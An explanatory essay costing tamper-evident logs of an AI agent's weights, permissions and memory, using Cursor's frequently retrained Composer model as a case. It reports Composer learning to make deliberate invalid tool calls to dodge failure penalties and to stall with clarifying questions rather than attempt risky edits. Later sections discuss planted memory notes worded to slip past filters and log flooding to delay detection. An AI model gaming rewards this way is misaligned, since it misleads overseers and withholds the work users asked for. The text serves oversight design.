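Agent A's operator releases new weights once or twice a month, so an auditor has weeks to fetch and test each version. By contrast, the company behind the code editor Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' interactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026).

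### A new version every five hours

Each cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into reward signals.
2. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing has got significantly worse.
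4. If the results are good, Cursor puts the new version into service.

This kind of training works best when the model being trained is the same one that produced the data. Slower releases would make the two differ more, so an operator that slowed down for its auditors would probably get a worse model.

Composer learned two bad habits this way. It often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and the training system at first threw away every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

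A log of digests would have revealed neither habit, because every version would have had a correct entry and probably a passing test report. Both habits came from the rules for calculating rewards, so an operator that trains this way should log a digest of those rules with each version. An auditor could then see when the rules changed and ask why.

### A year of weights

To estimate the cost for agent A, we assume that its operator matches Cursor's fastest pace all year and logs only weight changes. We also assume that the model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. That number of weights is realistic, since the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Composer 2's size as 1.04 trillion.

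```
entries:            8,760 hours ÷ 5 hours    =  1,752 a year
inclusion proof:    11 digests × 32 bytes    =  352 bytes
all the weights:    1,752 × 1 terabyte       ≈  1.8 petabytes a year
```

The log itself would fit on any phone, but an auditor who fetched every version of the files would need to download continuously at about 440 megabits per second.

To move weights between its own computers, Cursor sends only the differences from the previous weights after each training step. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that these compress to "a handful of gigabytes", because each step changes the model so little. If each five-hour update compressed to 5 gigabytes, a year of updates would take up 8.8 terabytes. As with a chain of adapters, one lost file would break the sequence, so the auditor should also fetch a full copy now and then. Fetching one a week would bring the total to about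 61 terabytes, a thirtieth of the original figure.

The auditor would still have to hash the whole terabyte each time. A Merkle tree over the file helps when an update leaves whole layers unchanged, but this training adjusts weights throughout the model. If one weight in a thousand changed, scattered at random, only about 0.03% of blocks of 8,192 weights would stay the same.

### Hashing large files

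Hashing is cheap if the computer does it at the right moment. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed the delivery of model files to a server run by Kubernetes, a common system for managing servers. The largest file was 140 gigabytes, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights:

| Method | Time for 140 GB | Same speed for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
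| Download only | 37 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Hash during the download | 37 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Hash in a separate pass afterwards | 57 minutes | 6.8 hours |

The separate pass added 53.4%, while hashing during the download added less than 0.1%. The pass read the file at about 118 megabytes per second, close to the limit of the server's disk, so most of the extra time was spent reading rather than hashing. The last column is an extrapolation. It suggests that, with a five-hour cycle, an auditor with this equipment could keep up by hashing during the download but would fall further behind every day by hashing afterwards.

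If a gatekeeper program checks the weights against the log, the operator's servers have to hash them too. Kliukovkin found that a server with a saved copy of a 140-gigabyte file could start in 11.7 seconds. Rereading the file to hash it would add about 20 minutes on the same disk. However, the file was a tiny model padded with random data, which the server didn't need to read to answer. A server with a real model of that size has to load all the weights anyway and could hash them while loading them.

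Hashing the weights after they reach the graphics processor's memory is safer. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes software that does this. On an ordinary processor, the paper's largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function. The fastest method on a graphics processor was between 11 and 269 times faster, and signing the result took about 9 milliseconds.

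The factor of 269 applies to SHA-3. Many ordinary processors have special instructions for SHA-256, the function used in most logs, so the gain for SHA-256 was at most a factor of 30 on the main test machine. Gan and Ghodsi didn't test anything near a trillion weights, which would have to be spread over many graphics processors.

Operators with thousands of customised models have more to hash. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that hashing 10,000 versions of 50 gigabytes each would take an ordinary processor 50 to 100 hours. They also say that hashing 100 gigabytes takes "several minutes". At three minutes per 100 gigabytes, the same collection would take 250 hours, so the estimates are only rough. Either way, the operator could divide the work among ten machines.

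### What recording an action costs

Changes to permissions and memory produce many small log entries, so the overhead of each entry matters more. Two prototypes give a rough idea of this overhead, although both record an agent's actions in general rather than these changes specifically.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a program that keeps a Merkle tree of everything an agent does on its owner's computer. Recording an action typically took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds, and the program could handle about 400 actions per second. Zhang estimates that a personal agent normally takes hundreds to low thousands of actions a day, so this capacity is ample for one person.

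Proofs were slow to produce. With 10,000 entries, a proof of only 448 bytes took 19 milliseconds because the program first loaded every digest in the tree. Zhang tried to test 100,000 entries but gave up because filling the log took too long. An agent taking 1,000 actions a day would reach that size in just over three months. The fault is in the program rather than in Merkle trees, and a tiled log avoids it.

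*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tests a faster design, which links records in a hash chain and groups every 100 of them in a Merkle tree. Writing a record typically took 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain text log, and each record took up 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of writes took about 30 milliseconds, because at every hundredth record the system also had to complete the tree and sign its root. Most of these tests used invented workloads, but five recordings of a real coding agent showed a similar pattern.

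At these speeds, few users would notice the logging, since most tool calls take far longer. But neither prototype shows that every change reaches the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues say completeness was not a goal.

### Permissions

Suppose the operator of agent A runs ten million copies, one for each customer. A reasonable guess is ten permission changes per customer per day. Booking the train journey took four changes in 21 minutes, so two or three such errands would produce about ten. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one action in a hundred changes its permissions. The daily count would be close to zero if the operator granted every permission at the start, and it could reach hundreds for a team of agents that constantly lent each other permissions.

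```
10 million agents × 10 changes   =  100 million entries a day
                                 ≈  1,160 a second
at 512 bytes each                ≈  51 gigabytes a day, 19 terabytes a year
```

An inclusion proof sent to a customer at the end of the first year would contain at most 36 digests, or 1,152 bytes. That is small enough that one permission log for everybody seems practical.

### Memory

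Memory changes more often. If an agent has 20 short conversations a day and rewrites its memory five times in each, it makes 100 writes:

```
10 million agents × 100 writes   =  1 billion entries a day
                                 ≈  11,600 a second
```

Agents that work in large teams could generate log entries much faster. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, discusses what goes wrong when a swarm of coding agents saves changes to shared code 1,000 times a second. If the operator logged every save, a dozen swarms would produce as many entries as the ten million personal agents.

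The operator can put the writes in a verifiable map and log only the map's root, rather than every write. With one signed root a minute, the public log gains 1,440 entries a day instead of a billion. After a year, a proof that a root is in the log needs at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes. The customer also needs a proof from the map that her memory is under that root.

Longer intervals mean fewer log entries but longer delays. The last column of this table assumes an agent that sends 1,000 messages in five minutes, like the one that had permission to send mail for an hour:

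| New root every | Log entries a day | Memory writes per batch | Messages sent before the next root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 86,400 | 11,600 | 3 |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 116,000 | 33 |
| Minute | 1,440 | 694,000 | 200 |
| 5 minutes | 288 | 3.5 million | 1,000 |
| Hour | 24 | 42 million | 12,000 |

Batching saves the most where each log entry costs money. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a blockchain, so that two companies in a dispute don't have to agree on whose log to trust. They estimate that logging 100,000 records on a cheap network would cost $2.30, with one root for every 100 records. At that batch size, a billion writes a day would cost $23,000. Publishing one root a minute instead would cost about $3.30 a day on the same network, or about $9,900 a day on Ethereum's main network.

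The operator must still add every write to the map. After a year, the map would hold 365 billion items and be about 38 levels deep, so a write on its own would change about 38 digests. Writes in the same batch share the digests near the root, which brings the average down to about 20 per write. A minute's batch would need about 14 million hashes, which would take an ordinary laptop 14 seconds. The operator must also compute a hidden position for each write, which takes longer than a hash, and read millions of old digests scattered across its disks. The positions and commitments alone would add 23 terabytes a year.

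Recording only the last version of each memory each minute would save work, but a note planted and removed within that minute would leave no trace. The map should keep every version, although they all become visible at the same time.

### What should wait for the log

A write that just misses a batch waits a minute for the next one to close. The server then has to compute the new root, and the witnesses take a few seconds to sign it, so the full delay could be nearer a minute and a half.

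The operator has to decide which changes the agent may use before they are logged. Making every change wait ensures that nothing unlogged takes effect, but a customer who says "call me Sam" then has to wait for the agent to learn her name. If changes take effect immediately, a planted note can do harm for more than a minute before anybody can see it in the log.

It seems better to decide whether an update must be published before use by the action it affects than by the type of change. Agent A could use a new note in conversation immediately, but make payments based only on notes already covered by a published root. Few customers would mind if their train ticket took another minute. The same delay makes little difference to weights that will run for five hours, so new weights can always wait. New permissions should also wait, but revocations should take effect at once.

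The agent's gatekeeper would have to enforce these rules. It would also need to identify which notes influenced a payment, which is difficult to do reliably. To be safe, it could hold every payment until the map includes the whole current memory.

### Compared with logs in service

The permission log would be about as busy as the web's certificate system. TechnologyChecker's *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) cites Cloudflare's count of 10.94 billion certificates logged in the first quarter of 2026, or about 1,400 a second. Several logs share this traffic. One of them, Nimbus2026, had 5.5 billion entries and was gaining about 170 a second, according to Cloudflare's public statistics site, Cloudflare Radar.

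Messaging companies already handle higher rates. Published figures from Apple and Meta work out to about 3,300 new entries a second for iMessage and at least 1,700 for Messenger. A log of memory changes for ten million agents would receive about three and a half times as many entries a second as Apple's, which is a large increase but not an absurd one.

| System | Entries or updates per second |
|---|---|
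| Agent A's weights | One every five hours |
| Nimbus2026, a single certificate log | 170 |
| Agent A's permissions, ten million customers | 1,160 |
| All web certificates, early 2026 | 1,400 |
| Messenger's keys | At least 1,700 |
| Apple's iMessage keys | 3,300 |
| Agent A's memory, ten million customers | 11,600 |

The cost of running a certificate log depends heavily on its design. Valsorda says Geomys runs a static log for $10,000 a year, including hardware, data centre space and bandwidth. MerkleMap quotes Let's Encrypt as putting the annual cost of its older logs at "approaching seven figures", but disputes that figure. Those logs gained 14–20 terabytes a year, and MerkleMap calculates that storing 20 terabytes in an Amazon database would cost $27,600 a year. It thinks the bill shouldn't exceed $200,000, even with large servers and several copies.

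MerkleMap's figure for storage is plausible, but the older logs also have to keep a busy database running. Let's Encrypt limited requests to relieve the load on the database's disks (*Nurturing Continued Growth of Our Oak CT Log*, 2022) and expects static logs to need substantially fewer resources (*Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, 2025). The difference hardly matters for agent A, because even a million dollars a year would come to ten cents per customer.

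### When logs break

A log can fail under load even if its operator can afford to run it. If entries arrive faster than the server can add them to the tree, the backlog grows until the log misses its deadline for adding them. Cloudflare explains that the operator can slow or stop new submissions, but doing so may break the uptime rules. Browser makers expect a certificate log to be available 99% of the time. According to Cloudflare Radar, the log Tiger2026h2 averaged 93% availability over 90 days.

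An agent's operator should have a second log ready, as certificate authorities do, and limit how many entries one agent can submit. Otherwise, an attacker could trick thousands of agents into writing useless notes, and the backlog of log entries would delay the one that exposed the attack.

Errors can do more lasting damage than overload, because nobody can edit a log to correct them. In 2021, a single flipped bit in a stored digest ruined DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log. DigiCert had already signed a tree containing the wrong digest, so repairing it would have looked exactly like tampering. The company had to stop accepting entries, and certificate authorities moved to other logs. If this happened to agent A's only log, customers would have to trust the operator's explanation of why it started a new one. Witnesses could help by signing the old log's last valid tree head together with the first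 tree head of its replacement.

### The shortage of readers

Ten witnesses signing one tree head a minute would add less than a megabyte of signatures a day, however many memory notes the map contains. Hashing adds little work if it happens during a transfer, and a few ordinary disks can hold a year of entries. Answering customers' lookups takes more capacity. With 100 writes a day, a memory reaches version 36,500 in a year, and a phone with no stored version needs 32 lookups, or just under 40 kilobytes, to find the latest one. If all ten million phones did this daily, the traffic would be up to 400 gigabytes a day. Phones that store the last version they saw need much less data.

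The limiting factor in logging frequent updates is the effort of judging the entries. For weights, the problem is time. Suppose a customer's payment service waits a day for an auditor to test new weights before it accepts payments from an agent running them. If the operator replaces the weights every five hours, it will have done so four times by then, so the service never gets to approve the version that is running, even if the files are fetched faster.

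The auditor could test one version a day, chosen at random. This would probably catch a habit like Composer's clarifying questions if it lasted a week and the auditor had a test for it. But a harmful version that ran for five hours would have about a 79% chance of going untested. Alternatively, the operator could run two versions of agent A. One would change every five hours and help with low-risk work such as drafting mail. The other would change once a month, after a full test, and only it would be allowed to spend money.

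For memory changes, the main limit is how much attention customers can give the log. If a customer took ten seconds to read each of the 100 notes her agent writes to memory every day and decide whether it was true, she would spend 17 minutes a day. Ten million customers would spend 2.8 million hours a day. Most of them won't do this, so a program on the phone has to pick out the few notes worth showing, such as those that mention money or a confirmation step. An attacker who knows what the program looks for can word a planted note so that it isn't picked out.
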